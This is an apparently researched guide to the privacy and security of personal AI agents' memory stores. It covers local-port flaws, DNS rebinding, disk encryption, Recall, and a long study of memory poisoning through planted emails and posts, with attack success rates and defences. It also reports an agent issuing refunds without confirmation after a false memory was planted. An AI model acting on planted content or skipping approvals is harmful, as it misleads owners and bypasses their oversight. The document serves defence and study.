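The developers have a point. Once hostile software is running in someone's user account, it can read most of their files, record what they type and wait for them to log in to the bank, so locking one folder won't stop a determined attacker.

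Much malware takes whatever it finds in known places and moves on, like the infostealer that took an OpenClaw user's folder without any routine written for OpenClaw. An agent's store makes this kind of theft more profitable because it gathers years of mail, chat and documents in one folder with a predictable name. Running the agent under its own user account stops ordinary programs in the owner's main account from accessing the store, provided the folder's permissions block other users.

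### People with access to the device

A partner who knows the laptop's password can read the store without opening Gmail. Google might send an alert if the partner signed in to the mailbox from another device, but opening a Markdown file on the laptop triggers no alert. The store may also contain messages that the owner has since deleted from Gmail so that nobody would find them.

Employers often manage work laptops with software that lets administrators install programs, inspect files and back up the disk. If an employee runs a personal agent on such a machine, mail from their private account ends up on the company's equipment and perhaps in its backups.

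Courts can order people to hand over relevant documents in their possession, and an agent's copy of an old email may count as one. Anyone who wants the local store itself usually has to go to the owner or seize the device. But Google, Composio, TinyHumans or a model company can each receive an order for the data it holds, and the owner may not learn of it at the time. This is another reason a log that lasts a year is useful.

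### Local ports and four flaws in OpenHuman

The parts of a desktop agent often communicate through a local port, a numbered address on the computer where a program accepts connections. OpenHuman's interface uses one to reach its core, which manages the memory and the connected accounts. The core listens on 127.0.0.1, an address that always means "this computer", so other machines can't connect to it directly.

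However, the owner's browser is also on this computer, and it runs code from every website the owner visits. A web page can try to send requests to a local port. The browser normally stops the page from reading the reply unless the local program allows it. One way around this is DNS rebinding, in which the attacker's domain name first points to the attacker's server and then switches to 127.0.0.1. The browser still treats both as the same website, so it lets the page read the local program's replies.

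GitLab's *CVE-2026-55837* (2026) describes a vulnerability in dbt-mcp, a connector for a data-analysis service. After the user logged in, a local server gave the user's access and refresh tokens to anyone who could reach its port. A web page could have collected them through DNS rebinding.

On 5 November 2026, public vulnerability records appeared for four flaws that exposed OpenHuman's local core or its data. TinyHumans had already fixed them.

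| Flaw | What went wrong | Who could exploit it | Safe from version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-49393 | One route into the core required a token, but another route to many of the same functions did not | A program on the same computer | 0.56.0 |
| CVE-2026-49405 | The core sent its stream of live events to anyone who gave a known or guessable client name | A program on the same computer, or a web page the owner had open | 0.56.0 |
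| CVE-2026-54145 | The core's access token was in plain text in the approval database and in debug logs | Anyone with those files, a backup of them or a support bundle | 0.57.5 |
| CVE-2026-54146 | On macOS, the desktop app put the token where other programs could read it | A program under the same login | 0.57.5 (the flaw affects 0.53.15 to 0.57.4) |

The event stream in CVE-2026-49405 included the assistant's replies and the raw results of its tools. If the agent had just looked up the client's email, the stream could have included the email's text. To read the stream, the page only had to be open in the browser while OpenHuman was running.

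CVE-2026-54146 could be exploited only by hostile software already on the computer. Such software could have read the Markdown files anyway, but with the token it could also send commands to the core. According to the published description, it could read the agent's memory and export sessions and OAuth tokens for services such as Gmail and Slack. This seems to conflict with the May documentation, which says the company holds integration tokens on its side. The local program could evidently access at least some usable credentials.

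The developers knew about this danger. In a copy of OpenHuman's source code on GitVerse, they wrote in comments that the desktop app should pass the token to the core directly in memory, because any program run by the same user could read it from the process's environment (a set of values attached to a running program). In the affected versions, the desktop app also put the token in the environment.

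Version 0.63.1, released in late July, included all four fixes more than three months before the records appeared, so the people at risk were those who hadn't updated. Updating may not be enough for CVE-2026-54145, because an old backup may still contain a working token. Most desktop tokens last only until the program restarts, but anyone who has configured a fixed token should replace it.

The four records show that a store can leak through the program that serves it, even if nobody copies a file from the disk, though none of them reports a real attack. The same batch of records also includes flaws that let an agent act without approval, which is a different problem.

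### What disk encryption stops

FileVault on a Mac, BitLocker on Windows and LUKS on Linux encrypt the whole disk, so its contents are unreadable without the key. Once the owner unlocks the disk at startup, the operating system automatically decrypts files for any program with permission to read them. Background sync depends on this because the agent has to write to its store while nobody is at the keyboard.

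| Situation | Does disk encryption protect the store? |
|---|---|
| Someone steals the laptop while it is switched off | Yes, if the password is strong |
| Someone steals it while it is asleep and locked | Mostly, though the key may still be in memory |
| Someone picks it up unlocked | No |
| Malware runs under the owner's login | No |
| A web page reaches the agent's local port | No |
| A partner or employer has a login that can read the files | No |
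| Someone finds an unencrypted backup | No |

Disk encryption is still worth turning on because people lose laptops, but it doesn't protect against most of the ways someone might read an agent's memory. Backups need their own encryption unless the owner excludes the agent's folder from them. Without a backup, OpenHuman can fetch most of its copy again from the connected accounts, but it can't recover the owner's own notes or anything since deleted from those accounts.

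An agent could add its own encryption and ask for a fingerprint before opening the store, but this is difficult to combine with background work. An agent that only saves new mail could encrypt each message as it arrives without a fingerprint, but one that merges new mail into old summaries overnight also has to read those summaries, so the key must be available to it while the owner is asleep.

### Microsoft Recall

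Microsoft ran into the same problem with Recall, a Windows feature it announced in May 2024. Recall takes a screenshot every few seconds, extracts the text and lets the user search everything they have seen. Microsoft emphasised that the screenshots and the analysis stayed on the PC, protected by disk encryption.

The data was processed locally, as claimed, but security researchers soon showed that this gave it little protection. Kevin Beaumont found that the extracted text was stored in an ordinary database in the user's folders. Alexander Hagenah published TotalRecall, a tool that copied it out. Disk encryption did not protect the text once the user had logged in. Microsoft postponed the launch in June.

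The redesigned Recall is off until the user turns it on. It encrypts the snapshots with keys tied to the computer's security chip, and the user must confirm their identity with Windows Hello, normally by face or fingerprint, before viewing them. The sensitive processing happens in an isolated area of memory that even an administrator's programs can't normally read. A filter is meant to leave out passwords and card numbers. Microsoft released this version on its Copilot+ PCs in April 2025.

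The redesign stopped attackers from simply copying the database, but Recall still has to decrypt data to show it to the user. In April 2026, Hagenah published a new tool that waited for the user to sign in to Recall and then took the decrypted data from the less protected program that displays it. He considered the encrypted store secure. Microsoft did not classify the problem as a vulnerability, and Anthropic had argued similarly about Claude Code.

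OpenHuman had a comparable feature, Screen Intelligence, in April 2026. It took a screenshot about every five seconds, analysed it with a model on the device, then deleted it and kept a text summary. Owners could exclude apps, such as a banking app or a password manager. Deleting the screenshots reduces what a thief can find, but the summaries still describe what was on the screen.

The 2024 version of Recall processed data more locally than OpenHuman's default settings did in May 2026, because it did its analysis on the PC. In both, any program running under the owner's login could read the stored text. That access made Recall's first database easy to steal, but it also makes OpenHuman's plain Markdown files useful, because programs like Obsidian can open them. Obsidian could not simply open a store protected as well as the redesigned Recall.

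## Handling false or hostile content in incoming data

Anyone who knows the owner's email address can add to an agent's store, although encryption and passwords limit who can read it. Background sync fetches strangers' messages along with everything else, and a model may summarise a message that the owner has not yet seen and may never open. A spam filter blocks some of this mail, but it is unlikely to stop a well-written message with one wrong date.

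Other accounts are open in the same way. In a March 2026 study of OpenClaw's heartbeat, Zhang and colleagues rated six channels by factors such as how often an agent reads them and how much damage false content could do. They rated the possible damage from email and workplace chat as critical, and rated calendar invitations lower for both frequency and damage. The ratings are worst-case judgements rather than measurements.

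### Statements, instructions and stored falsehoods

Suppose the client's meeting really is on Thursday. An incoming message could cause trouble in three ways:

- **A false statement.** An email in the client's name gives the day as Friday, and the agent repeats this to the owner. The same email could fool a person.
- **An instruction aimed at the agent.** The email contains a prompt injection, which might make the agent forward the client's file.
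- **A false fact stored for later use.** The agent notes that the client prefers Fridays, and proposes Fridays for months after the email itself has left its context.

Memory poisoning means getting false or hostile content into an agent's long-term memory so that it affects later behaviour. The content can be an instruction or a false fact. False facts are harder to detect, because software can look for the form of an instruction, but a message that says "Friday" instead of "Thursday" looks like a correct one. The sender need not be hostile, since a client who mistypes a date also puts a false fact into memory.

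OpenHuman stores an email containing a false claim as soon as it fetches the email, whereas in OpenClaw a model usually has to select the claim for saving. The published experiments cover OpenClaw and several memory systems used in research, but not OpenHuman.

### False posts in OpenClaw's background reading

Zhang and colleagues followed false content along a path from exposure to memory to behaviour: the agent reads something during a heartbeat, keeps it, and later acts on it. They built MissClaw, a private copy of Moltbook, a social site for AI agents that resembles Reddit, so that no real agents would see the false posts. Five OpenClaw agents with different personas then read posts in three domains, with three scenarios in each:

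- In software security, the post recommended a version of a real package with a known vulnerability.
- In finance, it promoted the riskier of two invented cryptocurrency services.
- In academic references, it cited a paper that does not exist.

None of the posts contained a prompt injection. They made ordinary claims, and the agents picked them up in the course of ordinary reading.

In the first experiment, the user asked a related question right after the heartbeat, in the same session. The agents were most vulnerable when a moderator had written the post and every comment agreed with it. Under those conditions, the agent with the "bold" persona followed the false claim in 61% of runs and the "sceptical" one in 17%, with an average of about 47% across all five agents. Removing the agreement among the comments weakened the effect more than removing the moderator's authority did.

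The second experiment tested whether the claim would carry over into a new session. After some unrelated tasks, the user prompted the agent to save what it had learned, with wording that ranged from a casual hint to an explicit request to review the session and update `MEMORY.md`. A third experiment repeated this with the false post among 19 harmless ones.

| The user's request to save | One post: saved | One post: affected a later session | One post in 20: saved | One post in 20: affected a later session |
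|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Casual hint | 27% | 18% | 9% | 4% |
| Polite request | 40% | 24% | 18% | 11% |
| Direct instruction | 64% | 42% | 13% | 7% |
| Explicit request to review and save | 91% | 76% | 29% | 18% |

The peaks of 91% and 76% therefore come from runs in which the agent had read a single post and the user then asked it, in the strongest terms, to save its findings. The bottom right figure of 18% is closer to ordinary use. Each condition had 45 runs (five agents in nine scenarios), so 18% is 8 runs, and small differences between rows mean little. Still, the user never asked the agent to save the false claim. An owner who ends each day by asking the agent to "save everything important" is making a reasonable request, but it raises this risk.

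Giving the agents web search reduced the 76% figure to 42% and the 18% figure to 11%, but it had little effect in the same-session experiment, where agents could choose not to search or could search and still believe the post.

The false claims also lost their provenance. An agent that searches the web to answer a question can show the user a link, but if it saves a claim during a heartbeat and recalls it a week later, the claim may look like background knowledge, so the user has less reason to doubt it.

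All of this concerns the OpenClaw version of 24 January 2026, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. Later versions include a fix, proposed on 16 February in issue #17804, that removes heartbeat turns from the session's transcript when there is nothing to report. Zhang and colleagues did not test the fix, but they argue that the main problem remains because the model still processes background content in the same context it uses to talk to the owner.

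The experiments also didn't test email. An email has no approving comments beneath it, which should make it less persuasive than the posts they tested, but it may carry a name the owner trusts. The experiments don't show which effect is larger.

### Planted messages in five memory systems

Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, tested emails and calendar invitations directly. They adapted five memory systems (A-Mem, Mem0, ExpeL, Letta and MemoryOS) to work as an office assistant and ran each with four models. Each assistant first built its memory from a simulated working week of 32 emails and events. It then received a planted message and, later, a harmless request from its user on the same subject. In one of the 16 scenarios, the message gave a false new address for a colleague, and the assistant later sent the colleague's mail there.

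The systems stored about 98% of the planted items, and the agents acted on them about 60% of the time. The storage rate is a poor measure of how persuasive the messages were, because these systems keep nearly everything they receive. Only Mem0 and ExpeL, which rewrite text before saving it, sometimes lost the planted content. Planting items in OpenHuman's store would presumably be as easy. ExpeL's agents were the least likely to act on a planted item, at 28–63% depending on the model, because ExpeL presents memories as examples of past work rather than as facts.

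Other experiments found much larger differences in what agents save. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) used documents and other outside content to plant false memories about the user, and succeeded in up to 99.8% of attempts with GPT-5.5. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, they succeeded in 15 of 200 attempts in the part of the test aimed at agents' actions. But once a planted memory was retrieved in a later session, agents on several models took the action the attacker intended in 60–89% of cases.

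Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Memory*, also found it hard to make the coding agents Claude Code and Codex overwrite their own memory files by showing them outside content. This finding comes from an initial exploration, so it is weak evidence that such attacks fail. In their main experiments, they placed hostile text in the files beforehand, and it influenced later sessions, though how much varied widely by model and goal.

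Wang and colleagues found that poisoning the memory of their live copy of OpenClaw raised the average rate of harmful actions from 24.6% to 74.4%. For Claude Opus 4.6, the most resistant of the four models, the rate rose from 10.0% to 44.2%. In one case, the agent initially asked for confirmation before issuing a batch of refunds, but issued them without asking after the researchers added a false record of routine refunds to its memory. The researchers planted these memories by prompting the agent directly, so the figures measure the effect of a poisoned memory, not how often an email would create one.

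A model's caution about saving is therefore worth a great deal, but it offers no protection in a program that saves everything automatically.

### Screening before saving and before use

Torres and colleagues also tested a defence with two parts: a policy that decides what the agent may save, and a screen that checks memories before the model sees them again. In the strictest version of the policy, a model scores each candidate from 0 to 1 on seven points, where higher is safer. The program rejects anything below 0.6 on potential for harm. For the rest it computes

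0.6 × (average of sensitivity and source trust) + 0.4 × (average of the other four points)

and rejects anything below 0.4. The other four points are whether the item contradicts existing memories, gives instructions, can be verified and has a clear future use. A second model then looks for signs that the message manipulated the first.

Suppose the client's genuine email about Thursday passes the harm check. The policy's guidance gives a client 0.3 for source trust. If the model gives 0.8 for sensitivity and an average of 0.7 for the other four points, the total is 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.61, and the program saves the email. A forged email that says Friday would probably get the same score.

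The planted items in this study mostly looked risky, because they aimed to redirect messages, leak information or extend the agent's authority. The strictest policy reduced the share stored to about 15% on three of the models. Adding the retrieval screen brought the share of attacks that succeeded from start to finish below 12%. A policy that judged only whether an item would be useful still let in 84% on average, so a filter that keeps junk mail out of an agent's summaries is a poor substitute for a security check.

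The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, which admitted 77% of planted items under the strictest policy. The retrieval screen reduced the attack success rate to 20%. This is a concern for owners who use a local model to keep their mail private, because a small model may be much worse at spotting planted content. In May 2026, the default summary model in OpenHuman's Local AI option was an eighth the size of Llama 3.1 8B.

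The defence made most models only slightly less useful. With A-Mem, a score for how closely answers matched the expected ones fell by about 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, though ExpeL and the agents running on Llama lost more. The 12% is probably optimistic, because Torres and colleagues used their own test of usefulness, chose the weights in the formula by intuition and did not try attackers who knew about the defence.

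Ordinary injection filters did worse. One trained detector caught none of the planted items. A GPT model prompted to look for injections caught 85% of those worded as commands but only 6% of those worded politely.

In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) tested false facts that contained no instructions. He added three false memories to the roughly 250 genuine ones in the chat history for each of 120 LongMemEval questions. The false memories made up 1.2% of the total, and accuracy fell from 85% to 30%. His own memory system, Aegis, screens everything it saves. This screening caught 83% of the hidden instructions in one standard test but none of the 360 false memories.

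He argues that no filter that uses only the text could do much better, because distinguishing true statements from false ones generally requires outside information. That seems right for a bare fact such as a date. If one email gives Thursday and another gives Friday, a contradiction check can detect the conflict but can't determine which day is correct.

### Ranking by source

A memory's source may help even when its text shows no sign of being false or hostile. Aegis ranks memories by a weighted sum that includes similarity to the question, with weight *s*, and trust in the channel, with weight *t*. Content from the user's own conversations gets a trust score of 0.7, and outside content gets 0. If the other terms are equal, an outside memory outranks one of the user's own when its similarity is higher by more than 0.7 × *t*/*s*.

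At the standard settings (*t* = 0.15, *s* = 0.60), this margin is 0.175. The false memories matched the questions more closely than the true ones by 0.32, so they still ranked higher, and accuracy was 32% instead of 30%. Raising *t* to 0.35 and lowering *s* to 0.45 widened the margin to 0.544, and accuracy recovered to 48%.

Karunanidhi then labelled the genuine evidence as outside content, with no false memories present. At the higher setting, the search no longer found the evidence for any of the 120 questions, and accuracy fell from 86% to 4%. He suggests capping outside content's share of the search results but has not tested this.

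A mailbox agent's evidence nearly always comes from outside content. With a two-way label (owner or outside), the client's real email ranks below the owner's own notes or, in a store that holds only mail, gets the same penalty as the forged one. Labels need finer distinctions to be useful here, such as whether the message continues an existing thread and whether the sending domain passed the mail service's checks. Even then, a message from a client's hijacked account would get the best label available.

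### Keeping the source attached

A label must also stay attached to content when it is summarised. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, found that when a model condenses outside content into a short memory, it often rewrites a web page's suggestion as the user's own habit or an established procedure. This happened in at least 96% of cases in scenarios based on AgentDojo, a standard test of agent security. The rewriting may also remove suspicious wording, leaving even less for a filter to detect.

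Their defence has the program, not the model, record where each memory came from. A claim in a summary gets no more authority than its least trusted source. If OpenHuman worked this way, a daily digest that combined the owner's notes with a stranger's email could not present the stranger's claim as the owner's. Before each action, the program checks the authority of the memories behind it:

- Looking something up can rely on outside content.
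- Sending, buying or changing a password needs the user's recorded confirmation, so outside content alone is never enough.

In the tests, no unauthorised high-risk action got through, and actions the user had confirmed still worked. This result depends on correct labels and a correct list of risky actions. The defence also does not prevent false answers. For example, looking up a meeting date counts as a low-risk action, so a user who is given the wrong date gets no warning and may travel on the wrong day.

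OpenClaw's July 2026 rule against moving outside entries into `MEMORY.md` applies part of this idea. An owner can test whether OpenHuman's summaries carry the provenance of their chunks in a form the model uses by asking the agent, for example, who said a meeting was on Thursday and when they said it.

### Separate sessions, locked files and quarantine

Reading incoming mail in a separate session prevents the text from remaining in the conversation with the owner. Zhang and colleagues list this among possible remedies but did not test it. OpenClaw uses a separate session for heartbeats only if the owner turns that setting on.

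Reading incoming data in a separate background session doesn't fully contain false or hostile content, because that session can still write to long-term memory if it has access to the files. The session's results also have to reach the owner, and they can carry such content with them. In OpenClaw's October version, a heartbeat that sends the owner no message can still leave a short note that the model reads when the owner next writes. An owner who wants a firm boundary can let the background session read mail and send alerts, but not edit memory.

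Locking the memory files is a blunter measure. Wang and colleagues told OpenClaw to wait for the owner's approval before changing them. The share of planted changes that went through fell from 87% to 5%, but the share of legitimate updates that did so also fell, from 100% to about 6%. The agent could not tell the two apart, so it nearly stopped learning. That may suit an owner who doesn't mind writing the memory file by hand.

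Instead of saving or rejecting a suspicious item, the program can quarantine it, holding it outside the agent's memory until the owner has reviewed it. A false alarm then does less harm because nothing is lost, but quarantine only works if the detector picks out the right items and the owner reviews them.

### The test behind a 92.5% detection rate

Agent Memory Guard is a free tool from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security. It checks everything an agent reads from or writes to its memory and can allow, redact, quarantine or block each item. It also takes snapshots, so an owner who discovers a poisoned entry can restore an earlier state. This helps when the owner doesn't know what else the entry has affected, but it also discards any genuine memories saved since the snapshot.

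Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* reports that the tool caught 37 of 40 attacks (92.5%) in its benchmark and flagged none of the 15 harmless samples. With only 40 attacks, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 80% to 97%. The false-alarm rate is even less certain, because a tool that wrongly flags 18% of harmless items would still flag none of 15 about one time in twenty. An 18% false-alarm rate would produce about 36 false alarms on a day with 200 new harmless items.

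The 40 attack cases cover prompt injection, leaked secrets, changes to protected entries and items of abnormal size. None of these categories includes plausible false facts, so the 92.5% doesn't apply to the kind of post that fooled OpenClaw or to the memories that got past Aegis. The project's leader describes the current rules as a first layer. The tool is open source, so anyone can read the rules, but tests against attackers who have done so are still only planned.

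### False alarms on ordinary messages

Nearly all the incoming content that a defence checks is harmless. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) ran four defences on ordinary conversations from LoCoMo with no attack present. Two of them, a filter for suspicious phrases and a check on sources, never blocked anything. However, the source check could not have blocked anything in this test, which treated every message as coming from the user, whereas hardly any messages in a mailbox come from the user.

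A model that screened each message before saving it blocked 9 of 2,250, or 0.4%. At that rate, an owner with 200 new items a day would find about 24 in quarantine each month. If the screen also caught one real attack that month, the owner would have to find it among 25 items. That is a manageable amount of reading, but marketing emails are full of urgent requests and would probably trigger more false alarms than friendly chats do.

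The screen at retrieval was less accurate. It withheld at least one memory from 14.9% of questions, or about five questions a week for someone who asks five a day. A reviewer who examined 50 of the withheld memories found real grounds for suspicion in only 2. The screen may have erred partly because it received each memory as a short extract, without the question or the original message. Bhowmik found no measurable loss of accuracy, but the test could have missed a change of a few percentage points. Together, the four defences increased the number of tokens by 4.5%.

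| Defence | Instructions aimed at the agent | Plain false facts | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening at saving | Catches many, with a capable model | Misses most | Small models let much more through |
| Screening at retrieval | Catches some that were already saved | Can notice contradictions | Withholds harmless memories |
| Source labels tied to actions | Prevents risky actions based on outside content alone | The same, but answers can still be wrong | Depends on correct labels |
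| Separate background session | Keeps them out of the main conversation | The same | Needs limits on writing to memory as well |
| Locked memory files | Blocks most changes | Blocks most changes | Blocks nearly all useful updates too |
| Quarantine | Depends on the detector | Depends on the detector | The owner has to review items |

An owner can combine several of these defenses without much loss: a separate session for reading mail, a capable model to screen what goes into long-term memory, and source labels that stay with every summary. Asking the agent to save something specific ("remember that the client moved to Thursday") is also safer than asking it to save whatever it found useful that day.

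The most dependable way to check for false facts is to use a source that the sender doesn't control. If one stored email gives the day as Thursday and another gives it as Friday, the agent should show the owner both, with the sender and time of each, instead of silently keeping the newer one. The owner can then call the client on a number that didn't come from either email.

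## How the agent's own errors reach later decisions

An agent can store the wrong day even when nobody has forged an email. The model can misread the client's real message, or read it correctly and miss a later one that changed the plan. Once the wrong day is in long-term memory, the agent can use it weeks later in a briefing, a reply or a calendar entry, when nobody is looking at the original email.

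### Six kinds of error

The parrot example in this table comes from a test of real memory systems. The others are invented.

| Error | What the messages contained | What the agent stored |
|---|---|---|
| Misread fact | The user is fascinated by parrots and reconsiders an old dislike of them | "Dislikes parrots" |
| Two people merged into one | A client and a supplier both have the name Anna Berg | One Anna Berg, with both people's prices and deadlines |
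| Proposal stored as a decision | "Could we do Thursday instead?" | "Meeting moved to Thursday" |
| Superseded date | Thursday in one email, Friday in a later one | "Meeting on Thursday" |
| Lost condition | "Thursday is fine if the survey is back by then" | "Client confirmed Thursday" |
| Guess stored as a fact | "Tom thinks the budget is probably about €40,000" | "Budget: €40,000" |

Every entry in the right-hand column looks like an ordinary fact, so an owner who reads "client confirmed Thursday" cannot tell that a condition is missing.

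Wrongly merging two people's records is probably the most damaging error, because it affects everything the agent stores about either of them. In March 2026, OpenHuman's documentation described a step that links references to the same person across services, so that "Anna" in Slack and an address in Gmail lead to one record. The agent needs this step to summarise a client's mail and chat together, but a wrong link can put a supplier's prices into a client's summary. Linking by email address is safer than linking by name, though several people may share an office address.

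### How often memory systems get facts wrong

Most memory tests check only the final answer, which doesn't show where an error began. In *HaluMem*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) checked each stage separately. They generated about 30,000 exchanges between an assistant and 20 simulated people, and listed the roughly 15,000 facts a memory system should take from them. Then they compared the list with what several systems stored.

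| System | Listed facts it found | Stored entries that were accurate | Changed facts it updated correctly | Changed facts it failed to update | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 74.1% | 59.6% | 62.1% | 37.5% | 67.2% |
| Mem0 | 42.9% | 60.9% | 25.5% | 74.0% | 53.0% |
| Supermemory | 41.5% | 60.8% | 16.4% | 82.5% | 54.1% |
| Memobase | 14.6% | 32.3% | 5.2% | 94.3% | 35.3% |
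| Zep | Not measured | Not measured | 47.3% | 52.3% | 55.5% |

When a fact changed, the systems wrote down a wrong new value in at most about 1% of cases. Far more often they missed the change, in many cases because they had never stored the original fact and so had nothing to update.

The test also checked whether an assistant's own mistakes get into memory. The simulated assistant sometimes mentioned a false detail that the user neither confirmed nor denied. Mem0 stored 43% of these details and MemOS stored 55%. In another example, the assistant named the user's supportive friends as Linda and Mark, the user mentioned "Linda and Joseph" in reply, and the system stored the name Mark.

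Irrelevant text made some systems much worse. When the researchers padded each person's history to a million tokens with unrelated conversations, the share of facts that Mem0 found fell from 42.9% to 3.2%. A mailbox full of newsletters might have a similar effect. But the chats were simulated, and GPT-4o did the grading. MemTensor, which makes MemOS, also helped build the test, and MemOS came first. The systems have probably changed since then.

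*Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) examines guesses that are stored as facts. Kwon gave Mem0 and another product, LangMem, a casual remark that a colleague had become an administrator. In all ten trials, both products stored the remark as an established fact, while a store that kept the original wording never did.

He then had five models decide whether to grant Alice's requests for access to a computer system, where she was really only a "viewer" with few rights. When the memory listed her as an administrator without any hedge, every model granted 81% of the requests. When it listed her as "probably" an administrator, the rate fell to between 0% and 40%. Adding the claim's source ("a user states") made little difference to four of the five models. Including "probably" therefore helped protect the owner, but a program tends to drop such words when it shortens text.

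Agents may lose signs of uncertainty less often when they take notes from email than from chat. *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026) reports an earlier analysis in which 55% of memory entries drawn from conversational hearsay no longer showed that the claim was uncertain, compared with 7% of those drawn from business email. An agent that copies both Slack and Gmail should probably trust its notes from Slack less.

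### How one error spreads

OpenHuman builds summaries from other summaries. A first summary might record that the client proposed Thursday, subject to the survey, and the next might shorten this to "client meeting Thursday". A summary built from that one can't restore the condition, because the model writing it receives only the summary below.

Repeatedly revising notes can make them less useful even when every source is correct. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) chose 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without notes and had a model write lessons from the correct solutions. GPT-5.4 still solved all 19 when the lessons were written in one pass over all the solutions, but only 10 by the tenth round when the lessons were revised after each puzzle. The researchers found that early mistakes affected later revisions, and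 that revisions dropped the conditions under which lessons applied.

Puzzles are very unlike email, but the difference between the two procedures matters for both programs. In July 2026, OpenClaw's developers described `MEMORY.md` as a file into which a model keeps merging new material, so it resembles the procedure that failed. OpenHuman's trees, in the May design, mostly add new summaries above the old ones. This avoids repeatedly revising one text, but each layer is further removed from the original email.

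Repetition can also make an error look well supported. One misread email can put the same error in the inbox summary, the client's summary and the daily digest. A search may then return three passages that agree, although all three come from the same email. OpenClaw's dreaming process has a related weakness. It favours entries that the agent has looked up often and in many contexts, but the agent looks up a busy client's meeting date often whether or not the date is right.

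An agent's mistake can return to its memory as apparent evidence. Suppose the agent gets the day of a meeting wrong and writes to the client, "Looking forward to Thursday." If the sync covers sent mail, it copies that message into the store, where it appears to come from the owner. If the client's reply quotes the line, the store then holds two apparent pieces of evidence for Thursday, both of which came from the agent's mistake. A program can prevent this by marking every message the agent wrote and never counting those messages, or quotations from them, as evidence.

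*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) describes the same loop in agents that learn from records of their past work. The agent retrieves a flawed record as an example for a new task, the example affects the result, and the agent stores that result as another record. For an agent that plans driving routes, every method of adding records did worse from the start than the same method with error-free records.

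The owner can also pass on an error, by asking "What should I bring on Thursday?" after the agent gives the wrong day. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Become Memories*, separated this effect from the effect of memory. They planted one error in the third turn of 15-turn conversations with two small models and followed it for twelve turns. With Qwen2.5-7B, the error raised the share of replies containing the false claim by 58 percentage points one turn later, but by only 4 points twelve turns later. The error lasted longer in memory, where a direct question could still bring it out. An error can therefore remain in memory even when it has been absent from the agent's replies for some time.

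They also tried repairs three turns after planting the error. Restoring only the correct conversation removed 27.5% of the remaining effect, restoring only the correct memory removed 70.2%, and restoring both removed 98.3%. An owner who corrects a stored entry should therefore also start a new conversation.

*MemDev-Bench* (2026) examined coding agents that used notes from a project's history, and traced 115 failures to those notes. The agents tended to adopt an old solution without checking whether it fitted the new task, and sometimes kept following it after evidence from the new task contradicted it.

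### The arithmetic of three steps

Suppose an agent processes 10,000 facts from a mailbox in three steps: it extracts them, summarizes them, and then summarizes the summaries. If each step preserves 98% of the facts and the errors are independent, about 94.1% (0.98³) are still correct at the end, and about 588 are wrong.

A briefing uses several facts at once. If it draws on ten, each with a 94.1% chance of being right, and errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.941¹⁰, or about 54%. The chance is much lower for longer chains. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer, on an agent that is 95% accurate at each step of a 20-step task. If errors are again independent, that agent would finish without an error only about 36% of the time.

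Errors at different steps are correlated, because a message that is confusing at one step is confusing at the others. If 2% of 10,000 facts go wrong at each of three steps, independent errors would affect about 588 facts in total. The total falls to 200 if the same facts go wrong every time, and rises to 600 if each step affects a different 200. As long as the rate stays at 2% a step, the independent figure is therefore close to the worst case, and overlap between the errors lowers it.

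The rate may rise above 2%, however, because a model that summarises a flawed summary can draw further wrong conclusions from it.

| Assumption | Facts wrong out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| The same facts fail at all three steps | 200 |
| Errors are independent | 588 |
| Each step ruins different facts | 600 |
| Errors are independent, but accuracy falls from 98% to 97% and then 95% | 969 |

Errors also come in groups. If the agent merges two clients' records, it might get a hundred facts wrong at once. This needn't change the average, but one owner may have no such errors while another has hundreds about a single client. The messages most likely to produce errors, such as negotiations and changes of plan, are often the ones that decisions depend on. Two hundred errors in such messages could do more harm than 588 scattered at random.

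The 98% figure is an assumption, and none of the systems in *HaluMem* came close to it. However, OpenHuman keeps the original text, so its errors would be in the summaries, and the agent could still find the right answer in the original.

### Facts that have gone out of date

A stored fact can be correct when the agent saves it and wrong a month later. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested changes that the user never states directly. In one example, a user who cycles to work every day mentions a broken leg months later. An assistant that suggests a bike route the next day has missed the obvious implication that the user has stopped cycling.

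The test placed each of 400 such scenarios in a chat history of up to 150,000 tokens and used three kinds of question. One asked directly whether the old fact still held, one assumed that it did, and one was an ordinary request that depended on the new situation. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 55.2% correctly overall, while GPT-5.4 answered 15.7% correctly.

In scenarios where the new information concerned the same fact as the old, Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 92% of direct questions but only 30% of questions worded as if the old fact were still true. Owners naturally ask the second kind. An owner who asks "What should I prepare for Thursday?" assumes the meeting is still on Thursday, and the agent would be much more likely to notice a change if asked "Is the meeting still on Thursday?"

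Five memory systems built on GPT-4o-mini scored between 5.1% and 17.8%, while the same model reading the history directly scored 8.7%. On the direct questions, the best system, LightMem, retrieved the new evidence 77.5% of the time, but it ranked the old entry first in 88% of searches and the new one first in 5%. LightMem could have dealt with the conflict earlier, when the new information arrived. It found the matching old entry in 60.5% of cases, but marked only 3.3% of those entries for updating.

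These scenarios are hard by design, and an email that says "moved from Tuesday to Thursday" is much easier. In Kwon's tests, Mem0 and LangMem both updated Alice's record when it came up in the conversation that she had lost her administrator rights. When the change happened somewhere the program had no access to, both kept the old record, and the agent wrongly granted 69% of requests with Mem0 and 75% with LangMem. Each condition had only 16 requests, but the cause is fairly clear. The agent likewise has nothing to sync when a client changes the date by phone.

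Assistants from large companies have the same difficulty. According to *Supersede* (2026), OpenAI reports that its system passed 75.1% of the company's own tests of updating outdated context, up from 9.4% in 2024. Google warns in its Gemini documentation that changes to a user's profile can take days to appear.

### When a sync fails without warning

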